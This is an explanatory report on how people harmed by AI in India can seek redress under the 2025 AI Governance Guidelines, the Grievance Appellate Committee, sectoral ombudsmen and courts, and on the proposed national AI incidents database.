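# Grievance redressal for people harmed by AI under India's AI Governance Guidelines

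## What the guidelines ask of organisations that deploy AI

The *India AI Governance Guidelines* are a committee's recommendations on how India should govern artificial intelligence. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) published them on 5 November 2025. They cover topics from computing power to copyright, and a small part concerns people harmed by AI systems. The committee recommends that organisations that use AI give these people a grievance redressal mechanism, which is a way to report a harm or concern to an organisation and get a response. "Redressal" is the usual Indian term for redress.

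### Origin and legal status

Work on the guidelines began in 2023, when the government formed an advisory group under its Principal Scientific Adviser. A subcommittee wrote a first draft, which the IT ministry (MeitY) published in January 2025. The draft drew more than 2,500 submissions. In July 2025 the ministry set up a drafting committee under Balaraman Ravindran, a professor at IIT Madras, to review the comments and write the final text. Most of the other members came from MeitY, its IndiaAI programme and the telecoms department. The rest were two fellows of the government think tank NITI Aayog, a law firm partner and a co-founder of iSPIRT, a technology think tank. The published list of members includes nobody from a consumer organisation or an ombudsman's office.

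The guidelines have no legal force, so no regulator can penalise a firm merely for ignoring them. The Committee thought that existing laws on information technology, data protection, consumer protection and crime could deal with many of the risks, and concluded that "a separate law to regulate AI is not needed" at this stage. In the press release for the launch, S. Krishnan, the secretary of MeitY, likewise said the focus was on "using existing legislation wherever possible" (MeitY, 2025). Beyond existing law, the Committee relied on voluntary measures such as codes of practice, technical standards and self-certification. It proposed incentives for firms that adopt them, including government endorsement, and expected some of these measures to become compulsory as the industry matured.

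The Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Rules, 2021 (IT Rules) already require intermediaries to have a complaints process. Intermediaries are entities, such as social media platforms, that receive, store or transmit electronic records for others. The guidelines would add something new for a bank, hospital or employer that uses AI in its own decisions, because it is not acting as an intermediary.

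The government has since moved towards legislation. EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026) reports that on 19 December 2025 the government still told the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of Parliament, that India did not need a single law across sectors at that stage. In April 2026, *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies* (Aryan, 2026) reported that the newly formed Artificial Intelligence Governance and Economic Group was set to argue for a unified legal framework. Krishnan himself said in July that India may need dedicated legislation (Kumar, 2026, *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns*). On 23 October the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said that AI's risks now warranted a law. He had promised a consultation paper within a month of 8 October, but Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models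 as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported on 6 December that it was late.

### Complaint, incident report and legal remedy

Suppose an employer's AI recruitment tool rejects an applicant with a disability. The applicant may want the employer to review the application and explain the rejection. The grievance mechanism is meant for complaints like this.

The applicant may also want the failure recorded, so that somebody notices if the same tool is turning away people elsewhere. The Committee proposes a separate national AI incidents database for this purpose, which would inform policy but would not decide individual cases.

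A job applicant who wants compensation or an order against the employer needs a law and a body with the power to apply it. In an annex on existing laws, the Committee lists four statutes for discrimination by AI hiring tools, including the Rights of Persons with Disabilities Act, 2016. It lists the Consumer Protection Act, 2019 for misleading advertisements about an AI service, and the Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023 for the use of personal data without consent.

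The guidelines do not require any of these steps to lead to another. An employer can settle a complaint without reporting it to the database. A report to the database does not guarantee the applicant a reply, and neither a complaint nor a report starts a legal claim.

### The passage on page 32

The main text on grievances is two paragraphs on page 32. They concern deployers, the organisations that put AI systems to use, as distinct from the developers that build them. *Why India's New AI Guidelines Matter to Every Business*, a legal commentary on Mondaq, interprets the term broadly to include banks that use AI for credit scoring, hospitals that use it to support diagnosis, and government departments that use it in policing or to administer welfare. Many of the people these systems affect did not choose to use an AI product.

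The Committee wants "individuals" to be able to report "harms or concerns". Under this wording, a complainant need not be a customer or have already suffered a loss. A woman whose face appears in a deepfake could complain to the company whose tool produced it, even if she has never used the tool.

Grievance channels should be accessible and "clearly visible", but visibility helps only people who suspect that software played a part in the decision. A job applicant who assumes that a human recruiter read the form has no reason to look for an AI complaints page, and the passage does not require organisations to tell applicants that AI was used. The Committee treats disclosure separately, under a general principle called "Understandable by Design".

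Grievance mechanisms should be available in several languages and formats. The Committee does not specify which, but elsewhere it describes AI services in agriculture, healthcare and finance that offer multilingual and voice-based support. A sensible reading is that a farmer who gets advice by voice in one language should be able to complain by voice in the same language.

People should also be able to complain "without fear of retaliation or undue burden". This matters most where the deployer has power over the complainant, as an employer, a lender or a welfare office does. The guidelines do not define "retaliation" or "undue burden". Requiring complainants to prove how a model reached its output could clearly count as an undue burden, since they do not have the records, but a deployer could equally take the term to mean that the form should be short.

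The Committee asks on page 32 for channels that are "responsive within reasonable timelines". Its advice to industry on page 42 is a little stronger: "resolution of such issues within a reasonable timeframe". Acknowledging a complaint on the day it is made might satisfy the wording on page 32, but it would fall short of the advice on page 42 because the issue would still be unresolved.

Finally, deployers should analyse complaints and use them to improve their products. This internal feedback mainly benefits later users. If a hundred applicants complain about a recruitment tool, the employer may find and correct the fault, but those applicants gain nothing unless the employer also reopens their cases. Often the deployer cannot correct the fault itself. A hospital that bought its diagnostic software has to take the complaint to the developer, and the Committee does not describe how. Page 42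 does extend the advice to developers, though, who would then have their own complaints channel.

The passage leaves open most of what would let a complainant hold an organisation to it:

- **Deadlines.** No number of days accompanies the word "reasonable". Indian rules can be much more exact: the Committee's own annex describes directions from the Indian Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT-In) under which organisations must report cybersecurity incidents within six hours.
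- **Appeal.** The Committee does not say where a person can go if the deployer rejects the complaint. An endnote draws a parallel with the Grievance Appellate Committee (GAC), a government-appointed panel for appeals against intermediaries' decisions, but does not propose opening that panel to complaints against other deployers.
- **Reasons.** There is no right to an explanation of the particular decision. "Understandable by Design" calls for explanations of how a system works, and only "to the extent technically feasible".
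- **Compensation.** The passage does not mention it.
- **Penalties.** A deployer that never sets up a channel faces no stated consequence.

### "Should" and "mandate"

The Committee returns to grievance mechanisms several times, and the force of its language varies.

| Page | Part of the document | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| 28 | Voluntary measures | Low-risk uses "may require only basic commitments", with grievance mechanisms as an example |
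| 32 | Discussion of accountability | Organisations deploying AI "should establish" mechanisms |
| 33 | Recommendations on accountability | "Mandate grievance redressal mechanisms with adequate feedback loops" |
| 42 | Guidelines for industry | Developers and deployers "should be guided by" a list that includes creating a mechanism |

Law firms have described the result differently. JSA (2025) tells clients that organisations "need to" establish effective, multilingual mechanisms, which sounds like a duty already in force. Khaitan & Co (2025) presents the same text as something the Committee "has recommended". This is closer to the legal position, because the guidelines cite no statute that imposes such a duty on deployers in general. The reference on page 32 to "accountability obligations" may suggest a duty, but a committee cannot create one by using that term.

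The "mandate" on page 33 is hard to dismiss as loose drafting. Another recommendation on the same page is to "impose obligations" on developers, deployers and end-users in proportion to their function and the risk, and it gives grievance redressal as an example. Three months later, Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), an official government summary dated 15 February, listed "mandating accessible grievance redressal mechanisms" among the Committee's recommendations. However, page 28 supports reading the whole scheme as voluntary, since it places grievance mechanisms among voluntary measures, which the Committee says are not legally enforceable.

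The text best supports a two-stage reading, in which organisations should set up complaints channels now and the government should make them compulsory later. This reading fits the audience of each page, because page 42 is addressed to companies, which can create a complaints desk but cannot mandate anything, while the recommendations on page 33 are mostly tasks for the state, such as enforcing laws and issuing guidance on them. It also fits the Committee's general plan on page 31, where voluntary compliance is "a first step" and binding enforcement may follow. Page 28 would then describe the minimum, with a complaints channel needed even for low-risk uses and possibly more for uses in health or finance. However, the Committee never says which law would contain the mandate or which regulator would enforce it, which weakens this reading.

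Khaitan & Co argues that mandated mechanisms have often worked well. It cites the IT Rules, under which it says platforms have resolved a significant number of content disputes themselves, but it gives no figures. The IT Rules scheme is compulsory, so the example supports the recommendation on page 33 more than it supports leaving the matter to each company.

### The action plan's timetable

The action plan on pages 38 and 39 divides the work into short, medium and long term, without dates. In the short term, the government would "prepare the groundwork" for the incidents database and grievance redressal mechanisms, and the expected outcome is infrastructure for both. "Effective grievance redressal for citizens" is a later outcome, most likely in the medium term, because the table lists it with the expected results of regulatory sandboxes (controlled settings for testing new products) and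 updated laws, which are medium-term actions.

The plan's medium-term actions include bringing the incidents database into operation, but there is no matching action for grievance mechanisms. Nor is there one to make them compulsory, unless the general item on amending laws "as may be needed" covers it. The Press Information Bureau's version of the plan has the same gap.

Page 31 gives a more definite period. MeitY "may publish a schedule" for compliance in the next 9 to 12 months, or between August and November 2026 if counted from the date of publication. The schedule would apply to "these measures", and the measures listed just before that sentence include transparency reports, self-certifications and peer monitoring, but not grievance mechanisms. MeitY could therefore have published the schedule on time without setting a date for complaints channels.

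### Graded liability

In the guidelines, the Committee also favours graded liability for harm caused by AI, under which an actor's responsibility depends on its function, the level of risk it could anticipate and the care it took. Khaitan & Co illustrates the difficulty of assigning responsibility with a medical AI system's wrong diagnosis, for which the developer, the hospital that bought the system and the physician who relied on it could each be at fault. A patient can complain to the hospital without establishing who was at fault, but has to establish this, or find a court that will, to claim compensation.

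The Committee says responsibilities such as grievance redressal, audits and transparency reports should be proportionate to function and risk. If a regulator or court treated a working complaints channel as part of due diligence, deployers would have a reason to run one even without a mandate. Complaint records would also be evidence of what a deployer knew. A hospital that had received twenty complaints about the same error, for example, would find it harder to argue that it had taken care. These are inferences from the proposal, as the Committee does not explain how it would weigh function, risk and care against one another.

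The approach can disadvantage the first person harmed. The Committee notes that AI systems can cause harm "despite reasonable precautions", and it refers to a Reserve Bank of India (RBI) committee that called for a "tolerant" stance in finance towards "first time/one-off aberrations". Under that stance, an early complainant could be right about the harm and still see no enforcement action against the bank. The advice concerns how regulators enforce rules, so it would not by itself stop a customer from seeking compensation. The Committee adds that the rule of law is paramount.

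Section 79 of the Information Technology Act, 2000 gives intermediaries immunity for unlawful third-party content if they do not initiate its transmission, select its recipient or modify it. In the Committee's view, this immunity would not seem to protect many AI systems that generate or modify content. That would help someone bringing a claim over a chatbot's output, but the Committee still wants Parliament to amend the Act to clarify how the law classifies AI systems and who is liable for them.

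The discussion was still going on almost a year later. In October 2026, Rediff's *DSCI Releases India-Focused AI Liability Guide For Agentic AI* (2026) reported that the Data Security Council of India, an industry body, had published a paper on how existing legal doctrines apply when AI agents act independently and several vendors are involved. The council wrote the paper for enterprises and invited industry to comment.

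## The Grievance Appellate Committees and other existing bodies

If a deployer rejects or ignores a complaint about an AI system, the complainant has to turn to a body that the guidelines did not create. The *India AI Governance Guidelines* lists some of these bodies in a table on pages 40 and 41, with "handling grievances in their respective domains" as one of their functions. They include the GAC, which hears appeals against intermediaries' decisions, and sectoral regulators such as the RBI for banking and the Telecom Regulatory Authority of India (TRAI) for telecoms. The table, which the Committee calls illustrative, omits the Data Protection Board, the consumer commissions and any body that deals specifically with employers.

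### How an appeal to the GAC works

A person must first complain to the platform's grievance officer, whom an intermediary has to appoint under the IT Rules. The officer has 24 hours to acknowledge the complaint. Amendments in force since 20 February 2026 shortened the deadlines for what follows:

| What the platform must do | Earlier limit | Limit since February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Resolve an ordinary complaint | 15 days | 7 days |
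| Resolve a request to remove most kinds of prohibited content | 72 hours | 36 hours |
| Act against intimate images or impersonation, including morphed images, after a complaint by or for the person shown | 24 hours | 2 hours |
| Remove unlawful content after a court order or government notice | 36 hours | 3 hours |

Anyone unhappy with the officer's decision has 30 days to appeal to the Grievance Appellate Committee (GAC). Sources differ on how long a person must wait if the platform does not answer. Under Rule 3A of the IT Rules, as reproduced by the legal database Indian Kanoon, a person can appeal once the platform misses its deadline for resolving the complaint. On its website, the GAC instead tells people to appeal if they have had no response within 30 days. A woman who reports an intimate deepfake could therefore appeal after two hours under the rule, but would have to wait a month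 under the website's guidance.

Appeals are free and take place entirely online. The procedure covers complaints by "users or victims", so the woman in the deepfake can use it without an account on the platform, but she must verify her identity through Aadhaar, the national biometric identity system. The rule requires the GAC only to "endeavour" to decide within 30 days.

According to *The Grievance Appellate Committee*, a study by the digital rights group SFLC.in, the government set up three panels in January 2023 to decide the appeals. Each had a chairperson from a ministry and two independent members, one a retired civil servant and the other from the private sector. SFLC.in points out that the panels included no experts on law or human rights.

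The panels' orders bind the platform, but Rule 3A does not provide for compensation. A successful appellant may therefore get an account restored or content removed but has to seek money elsewhere.

### Which complaints the GAC can hear

The GAC can review only what an intermediary has decided or failed to decide. That excludes a bank's refusal of a loan and an employer's rejection of an applicant, regardless of what software produced the decision.

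The Committee finds it unclear how the legal definition of an intermediary applies to AI systems that generate data from a user's prompt or autonomously, though the definition is broad enough to include search engines and cyber cafes (p. 19). A chatbot company stores its users' conversations, much as an intermediary would, but it also produces the answers. It could therefore count as an intermediary when a user complains about a locked account, but not when the same user complains about bad advice.

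The February 2026 amendments partly address this problem. They impose duties, including labelling, on intermediaries that offer tools for making synthetic audio, images or video, which implies that at least some providers of these tools are intermediaries. The definition of synthetic content does not cover plain text, so a complaint about a video generator is more likely to reach the GAC than one about a chatbot's written answer.

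The GAC has also read its own remit narrowly. SFLC.in appealed for a client whose Google account was blocked over material on a YouTube channel that the client had not created. The GAC rejected the appeal because, it said, Gmail was a service provider and not an intermediary. This is surprising, because an email service receives, stores and transmits messages for other people, which is almost exactly what the statutory definition of an intermediary describes. SFLC.in tried again, and the GAC replied that it was not a suitable platform for the complaint. One client's case does not establish a policy, but it suggests that the GAC might also turn away complaints about chatbots.

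### The GAC's record

The number of appeals rose quickly in 2025. The table combines the count for June 2024 with later totals from SFLC.in. The last column is the difference between the two columns before it.

| Date | Appeals received | Disposed of | Pending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 June 2024 | 1,065 | 937 | 128 |
| 8 January 2025 | 2,322 | 2,081 | 241 |
| September 2025 | 5,276 | 5,087 | 189 |
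| 26 November 2025 | 5,989 | 5,815 | 174 |

These counts are consistent with one another as running totals. About 350 appeals arrived each month between January and November 2025, so the 174 pending at the end were roughly two weeks' work. This fits one SFLC.in interviewee's statement that the panels resolve appeals within 30 days.

Another figure from January 2025, an average of more than 300 appeals a month in the GAC's second year, does not match the total for both years, since eight months at that rate would have exceeded that total. The figure may describe only the busiest months.

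An appeal can also be "disposed of" without the complainant winning. Of the 2,081 appeals resolved by January 2025, 980 (47%) ended in relief. The same announcement counted 1,214 orders, so at least 867 appeals seem to have ended without one. Two of SFLC.in's appeals suggest how this can happen. YouTube restored a channel immediately after SFLC.in filed an appeal, and WhatsApp restored an account while the appeal was open, without SFLC.in ever receiving a decision. Filing an appeal can evidently prompt a platform to reconsider, which helps the user even if the GAC never rules. The later totals do not include how many appeals ended in relief, so it is unclear whether more people succeeded as the caseload grew.

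The GAC does not publish its decisions. When SFLC.in used the Right to Information Act to ask for the orders and for details of the intermediaries involved, the ministry's Cyber Laws Division replied that it did not maintain this information. Nobody outside the system can therefore count the appeals that concern AI, and a person with a deepfake complaint cannot look up how the panels treated an earlier one. It is also hard to judge whether platforms comply. One interviewee told SFLC.in that platforms do not honour the GAC's orders, yet SFLC.in's study also lists "active compliance" among the GAC's achievements.

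### The Delhi High Court's rulings

Earlier in 2026, the Delhi High Court sent three advocates to the GAC after they went to court over WhatsApp's ban on their accounts. WhatsApp had lifted the bans by the time of the hearing, but the court's order records the advocates' complaint that they still could not access all their data. LiveLaw reported that Justice Purushaindra Kumar Kaurav told them to use Rule 3A, which the judge considered an "efficacious" mechanism.

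Later cases made this confidence look optimistic. The Students' Federation of India appealed to the GAC on 12 August over its blocked Instagram account. It had no decision by 24 September, 43 days later, and the Delhi High Court asked the GAC to give one (Jha, *Delhi High Court asks Centre to decide SFI's plea*). The case shows that the GAC can miss the 30-day target even when the appellant is a well-known organisation with lawyers, but it is weak evidence about the average wait, because people whose appeals go smoothly do not end up in court.

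In October the court considered appeals that the GAC had closed. It held that the GAC cannot reject a suspended user's appeal on the ground that the platform has not supplied information, as Thapliyal (2026) reported in *GAC Can't Reject Account Suspension Appeals Due to Lack of Information*. The platform usually holds the evidence about why it suspended an account, and it would have little reason to supply that evidence if failing to do so ended the appeal.

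On 27 October, in *Sarthak Bhagat v Union of India*, the court ruled that an Instagram user could not get a writ against Meta, which owns the platform. A writ is an order that a High Court can issue under Article 226 of the Constitution. Instagram had disabled Bhagat's accounts for violating its community standards, without giving specific reasons. He tried the review process in the app and then appealed to the GAC on 11 September, but told the court that the appeal was still pending after 30 days. Justice Amit Mahajan held that a writ was not available because Meta does not perform a public function. The judge also declined to direct the central government to make Meta comply with the IT Rules. Bhagat would have to bring a civil suit instead, as Jha explained in *Instagram account block by Meta has to be challenged*. The court reached a similar result over a suspended X account, according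 to TaxGuru's *Writ Against X Account Suspension Not Maintainable* (2026).

The reasoning in *Bhagat* would probably apply to most private AI companies, since no law requires them to offer their services either. But the High Courts can issue writs against a government department that uses AI, because it is part of the state.

A civil suit is generally slower and more expensive than an appeal to a Grievance Appellate Committee, but it gives the complainant a better chance of seeing the evidence. In August 2026, in a suit by the stock market adviser Aakanksha Gupta, the Delhi High Court ordered Meta to produce the material it had relied on to disable her account (Prasad (2026), in *Delhi High Court Directs Meta To Disclose Material*). Someone challenging an AI system's decision would often need a similar order.

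### Four cases

The Committee's annexes list laws that could apply to AI, but they do not match each harm to a body that can hear the complaint. The table does this for four cases.

| Harm | Law in Annexures 3 and 4 | Where to complain | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake on a social platform | Information Technology Act, 2000; Bharatiya Nyaya Sanhita, 2023 (the criminal code) | Platform, then GAC; police; courts | Removal, prosecution, damages |
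| Loan refused by a scoring model | RBI rules on digital lending; no entry for refused loans in Annexure 4 | Lender, then RBI ombudsman in limited cases | Order to correct a service failure, compensation |
| Job applicant rejected by a hiring tool | Four statutes on particular kinds of discrimination | Depends on the kind of discrimination | Often only a recommendation |
| Harmful advice from a chatbot | Consumer Protection Act, 2019; no entry for harmful advice in Annexure 4 | Consumer commission if the user paid; civil court | Refund, compensation |

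Existing bodies handle the deepfake case best. The person shown can demand that the platform act within two hours and can appeal to the GAC if it does not. She can also go to the police, because the annexes list cheating by personation, forgery and defamation among the offences that may apply. The appeal is the weak point, because a video can spread widely in the 30 days that the GAC allows itself, and an order against one platform does not remove copies from another. A court can issue an urgent injunction, but she would need a lawyer.

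Although a deepfake uses somebody's face, the Data Protection Board might have no jurisdiction if the maker took the face from photographs on the victim's open social media profile. The Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023 does not cover personal data that people have themselves made public.

An applicant who is refused a loan first complains to the lender, and can go to the RBI ombudsman if the lender rejects the complaint or does not reply within 30 days. The ombudsman can order the lender to correct a deficiency in service and pay compensation, but the scheme excludes disputes about a lender's commercial judgment. The decision to grant or refuse a loan is normally such a judgment, even when a model produced the applicant's score.

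The applicant therefore needs to find a fault in how the lender handled the application. One could be the bank's failure to explain the refusal, since the RBI's fair practices code asks banks to give the main reasons in writing. Another could be a mistake in the applicant's credit record, and the ombudsman can also hear complaints about credit bureaus. An applicant whose data is correct, but who gets a lower score from the model for living in a particular district, has a much weaker complaint. In Annexure 3, the Committee says it now expects the RBI's digital lending guidelines to include disclosure duties and fairness audits for AI credit scoring. These would help, but the ombudsman cannot enforce them while they are only expected.

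Data protection law may eventually offer another route. The 2023 Act requires organisations to ensure that personal data is accurate and complete when they use it to make a decision about someone. This duty and most others take effect in May 2027 under rules the government notified in November 2025. The Board can then investigate and impose penalties, but the money goes to the state and the Act gives the applicant no compensation.

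**The rejected job applicant.** No single body hears complaints about discrimination in hiring, and the route depends on who the applicant is:

- A person with a disability can complain to a disability commissioner, who can investigate but normally only recommends action.
- A transgender applicant can rely on a 2019 Act that forbids discrimination in recruitment. It requires every establishment to have a complaints officer, so the complaint goes back to the employer.
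- A woman can invoke the Code on Wages, 2019, which bars sex discrimination in recruitment for the same or similar work.
- A member of a Scheduled Caste or Scheduled Tribe can go to the police under the 1989 atrocities Act. That is a criminal statute, and it may be hard to fit a statistical bias in software to an offence that a person commits.

None of the four statutes clearly covers an applicant whom the tool rejected because of age, religion or home region. The Constitution's equality guarantees mainly bind the state, so they help more with government jobs than with private ones. All these applicants would also struggle to prove discrimination, because a single rejection does not reveal a pattern. Somebody would have to obtain the employer's records for many applicants, and a civil court is more likely than a complaints officer to order the employer to produce them.

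Suppose a chatbot tells a user to stop taking a prescribed medicine and the user falls ill. The Committee's closest example in Annexure 4 is misleading advertising about an AI service, which would help only if the company had exaggerated what the chatbot could do. Annexure 3 is more useful because it mentions deficient services, for which a consumer commission can order a refund and compensation. However, the Consumer Protection Act excludes free services, so a subscriber could bring a claim that a user of the free version could not, even if both received the same answer. If a hospital provided the chatbot as part of paid treatment, the patient could complain about the hospital's service as a whole.

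The Central Consumer Protection Authority can penalise misleading claims about AI and order corrective advertising. It acts for consumers as a class, so it does not replace an individual claim. The main option for the user of a free chatbot is a civil suit for negligence, in which the user would have to prove that the company owed a duty of care and that the advice caused the illness. This user has the least clear route to a specialised body of the four people.

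### Complaints against government departments

When the deployer is a government department, a person can complain through the Centralised Public Grievance Redress and Monitoring System (CPGRAMS), an online portal. A farmer whose welfare payment stops after an automated check could use it without knowing that software was involved. The portal received 163,750 complaints in February 2026, and departments are expected to resolve them within 21 days. People can appeal within the system, and 31,326 did so that month. However, CPGRAMS passes a complaint to the department concerned and is not an independent tribunal. If the department stands by the software's result, the farmer may still need to go to court.

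## The AI incidents database and its feedback loops

The regulators, panels and courts that handle complaints each see only part of the harm that AI causes in India, and none of them is responsible for combining what they see. The Committee proposes a national AI incidents database to do this. It wants policymakers to learn what kinds of harm occur, how AI contributes to them and what the main causes are, so that India can classify the risks of AI systems based on real cases.

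### How the database would work

The *India AI Governance Guidelines* describe a federated system (pp. 26–27). Sectoral regulators or other authorised bodies could run local databases, and a central system would query them and collect their data. For example, the RBI might record failures in banking, and a health authority might record failures in diagnosis. All the databases would have to use the same schema, or set of fields for each record. Otherwise nobody could reliably count a bank's "incorrect decline" and a welfare office's "failed verification" together, even if the same fault caused both.

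Individuals, companies, public bodies and regulators could all send reports. To persuade companies to report their own failures, the Committee recommends protecting confidentiality and collecting reports "without the threat of penalties". It does not explain whether a company would be safe only from penalties for filing a report, or also from penalties for the harm that the report describes. The narrower reading fits better with page 31, where the Committee wants regulators to enforce the law when the use of AI has broken it, but the broader one would give companies more reason to report.

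The Committee also wants the database to include classified intelligence on AI-enabled disinformation and cyberattacks. This could make it harder to open the records to researchers or the public, and the Committee does not discuss public access.

It also does not name an operator for the database on these pages. According to Raju and Ravindran's *AI Incident Reporting Framework for India* (2025), a technical secretariat would have run the database under the January 2025 draft. Geetha Raju and Ravindran, the Committee's chairman, work at the Centre for Responsible AI at IIT Madras. Their discussion paper came out a month before the guidelines, which cite it as forthcoming.

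### What counts as an incident

The Committee gives two definitions of an AI incident. On page 26 it cites the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which defines an incident as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm can be injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of human rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment.

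The glossary on page 44 defines an incident more broadly, covering malfunctions, unintended results and unpredictable behaviour that could harm someone or infringe their legal rights, even if no harm has happened. If a clerk notices that software has wrongly refused a benefit and corrects the decision before any payment stops, the case is an incident under the glossary but not under the OECD definition.

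The glossary is narrower than the OECD definition in another respect. It may not cover a deepfake generator that does exactly what a malicious user wants, because the generator has not malfunctioned and its output is not clearly "unintended". The OECD definition covers this case because it includes harm from the use of a system. The regulators running local databases would need to know which definition to apply, or their totals would not be comparable.

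Raju and Ravindran propose a longer list of harms that includes financial loss, damage to reputation, psychological harm and the denial of fair access to public assistance. A wrongly refused benefit is plainly an incident under their definition, whereas under the OECD's someone would first have to decide whether the refusal violates human rights or damages property.

### One pension in two systems

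Raju and Ravindran mention facial recognition systems that verify elderly pensioners in rural areas. Suppose one of these systems fails to match a widow's face to her photograph, and the welfare department stops her pension.

She can complain to the department, which should have a grievance mechanism under the guidelines. An official could check her identity another way and restore the pension. The department should also analyse complaints and use them to improve its system, which is the first of the Committee's two feedback loops. For example, it might find that the software often fails for people over 80 and ask the supplier to correct it.

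The second loop begins with a report to the incidents database. Analysts would combine the widow's report with others, and policymakers would use the results to identify emerging risks and strengthen oversight. They might discover that departments in three states had bought the same failing software, but the proposal would not require anyone to restore her pension.

| | Complaint to the department | Report to the database |
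|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Resolve her case | Find patterns across many cases |
| Possible result for her | Pension restored | None promised |
| What may change later | The department's own system | Risk frameworks, policy and oversight |
| Who may benefit later | Other pensioners of that department | People affected by similar systems anywhere |

The Committee recommends on page 32 that grievance systems be separate from the database, but it does not explain how a complaint becomes an incident report. The widow would therefore have to file a complaint to get her pension back and a separate incident report to warn other states. She is unlikely to do both, because she may know only that her pension has stopped. Raju and Ravindran point out that people often use what looks like ordinary software without realising that it relies on AI.

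The department is better placed to file the report because it knows what software it uses, but the Committee would only encourage it to do so. If 500 pensioners complained and the department settled every case without reporting it, the database might contain no record of the problem, and a fourth state could buy the same software without knowing about it.

### Reasons for and against separation

The Committee gives no reason for the separation on page 32, but its emphasis on confidentiality on page 27 suggests one. Raju and Ravindran, who make the argument more directly, would remove the names of both the reporter and the responsible organisation before publishing an incident, partly so that deployers can report candidly without worrying about their reputation.

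A complaint cannot work like this, because the department has to know who the widow is before it can restore her pension, and an appeal body has to know which department made the decision. If a hospital expected patients to use its incident reports against it, its lawyers would probably advise it to report as little as possible.

Keeping complaints separate from the database also has drawbacks. Raju and Ravindran give the example of an AI application used in ten regions where only four or five communities report incidents, so the data does not represent the harm people experience. Complaints could fill some of these gaps because people have a personal reason to complain, whereas a report to the database mostly helps others. If policymakers never see the complaints, they may underestimate the harm in places where few people know about the database.

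Someone who mistakes the database for a complaints service could also wait for a reply that never comes and miss an appeal deadline, such as the 30 days allowed for appeals to the GAC.

The systems could stay separate and still share information. A complaints desk could send the database a description of each AI-related case without the complainant's name, and the database's reporting form could list where people can seek a remedy. The wording on page 32 does not rule this out, but the Committee does not propose it.

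### The IIT Madras framework

Raju and Ravindran connect reporting and redress more closely than the Committee does. They propose an ombudsman body to run a federated database and manage each incident through six stages: identification, reporting, assessment, publication and notification, response, and resolution.

Developers and deployers of high-risk systems would have to report incidents, while reporting would be voluntary for low- and medium-risk systems. Citizens could report through a website or a messaging service such as WhatsApp, in regional languages and anonymously. The staff would also collect cases automatically from news articles, court filings and other databases.

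An analyst would then check whether the report was true and assess the incident's severity, partly by the number of people affected. People reporting incidents would not need to supply proof, which would help someone like the widow. However, Raju and Ravindran acknowledge that the analyst may need the deployer's logs to establish what happened. In that case, the deployer would have to cooperate in investigating its own failure.

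After publication, the responsible organisation and its regulator would receive a note describing the incident, and the organisation would have to explain what it had done in response. In the case of a US insurance algorithm that denied care to elderly patients, Raju and Ravindran suggest immediately restricting the algorithm and reimbursing those affected. This goes well beyond the Committee's proposal, because a report could lead to money for the people harmed.

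The framework also has a two-tier grievance process. A person would complain to the organisation first and could then escalate the case to a national level, with independent review by qualified people. For pension verification and similar uses, Raju and Ravindran add toll-free voice reporting, local helpers and faster resolution.

Much of this is still an outline. The deadlines for acknowledging a report and responding to an incident are placeholders (N, M and K). Mandatory reporting would depend on a risk classification that India does not yet have. Citizens would be the last group to gain access, after a closed community of trusted reporters, the organisations with a duty to report and those reporting voluntarily. The experts Raju and Ravindran consulted also advised that the database only collect incidents at first, and take on monitoring and regulation later. In its early years it might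 therefore do little more for the widow than the Committee's version would.

The ombudsman's independence is also uncertain. Raju and Ravindran call for an independent body but would place the incident management board under the IndiaAI Mission, a government programme that also promotes the adoption of AI. The database would also protect companies' reputations only partly. It would hide their names, but they would have to publish alerts about the incidents on their own websites.

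Another proposal is a public register of AI systems used by government, including those for welfare benefits. A local helper could check it to find out whether software had contributed to stopping the pension.

### Designs from telecoms and banking

The telecoms department's Telecommunication Engineering Centre has drafted a standard for the schema of an AI incident database in telecoms and critical digital infrastructure, and consulted on the draft in May 2025. Avinash Agarwal, an official at the Centre who later sat on the Committee, had already worked on the problem with Manisha Nene of the Defence Institute of Advanced Technology. In *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025), they argue that existing databases lack the detail and common structure needed for consistent analysis, and they add fields such as incident severity.

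The telecoms department has taken similar work to the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecoms. In June 2026 the department proposed revisions to a draft international schema for AI incidents in cable networks (ITU, 2026). ITU says the draft covers problems such as poor service quality, gaps in accessibility and bias. Some of these categories could apply to welfare or hiring, but a national schema would also need fields such as lost income and whether anyone had corrected the decision.

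In August 2025, the RBI committee on responsible AI recommended a tiered system for reporting AI failures in banking. These would include bias, unintended outcomes and decisions that a bank cannot adequately explain. The system relies on good-faith disclosure, similar to the Committee's promise of reporting without the threat of penalties. It could record problems that a fraud or cybersecurity report would miss, such as a credit model that gives lower scores to people from one district. But the bank would make the report, and an applicant refused a loan might never hear of it.

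### CERT-In and security incidents

The Committee wants to use the existing reporting system of CERT-In, the government's computer emergency response team, to monitor vulnerabilities in AI systems. CERT-In's 2022 directions set the six-hour deadline for reporting cybersecurity incidents and require organisations to keep logs for 180 days.

On 4 November 2026 CERT-In issued guidelines on AI security audits that apply the same six-hour reporting limit to AI-related security incidents in government and private organisations, according to Business Standard's *Cert-In calls for AI security audits, six-hour incident reporting by firms* (2026). Under the guidelines, organisations should classify their systems into four levels of risk and audit them in nine areas, including bias and explainability. Hindustan Times' *Cert-In issues AI security audit guidelines, sets 4-tier risk framework* (2026) reports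 that the guidelines do not state their legal basis, when they apply or what happens to organisations that ignore them. The 2022 directions, issued under the Information Technology Act, still apply to AI incidents that are also cybersecurity incidents.

The widow's case would probably not qualify as a security incident, because an ordinary failure to recognise her face is not a breach of security. The department would have to report the failure if an attacker had tampered with the facial recognition system. Raju and Ravindran consider CERT-In's earlier rules insufficient because AI also causes harm unrelated to cyber threats. The new guidelines could still help her indirectly. An audit for bias might detect the fault, and logs kept for 180 days could help show why the check failed if she complained in time.

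### Status in December 2026

No national AI incidents database, or sectoral database for AI harms in general, appears to have opened by 6 December 2026. The action plan had scheduled the national database for the medium term.

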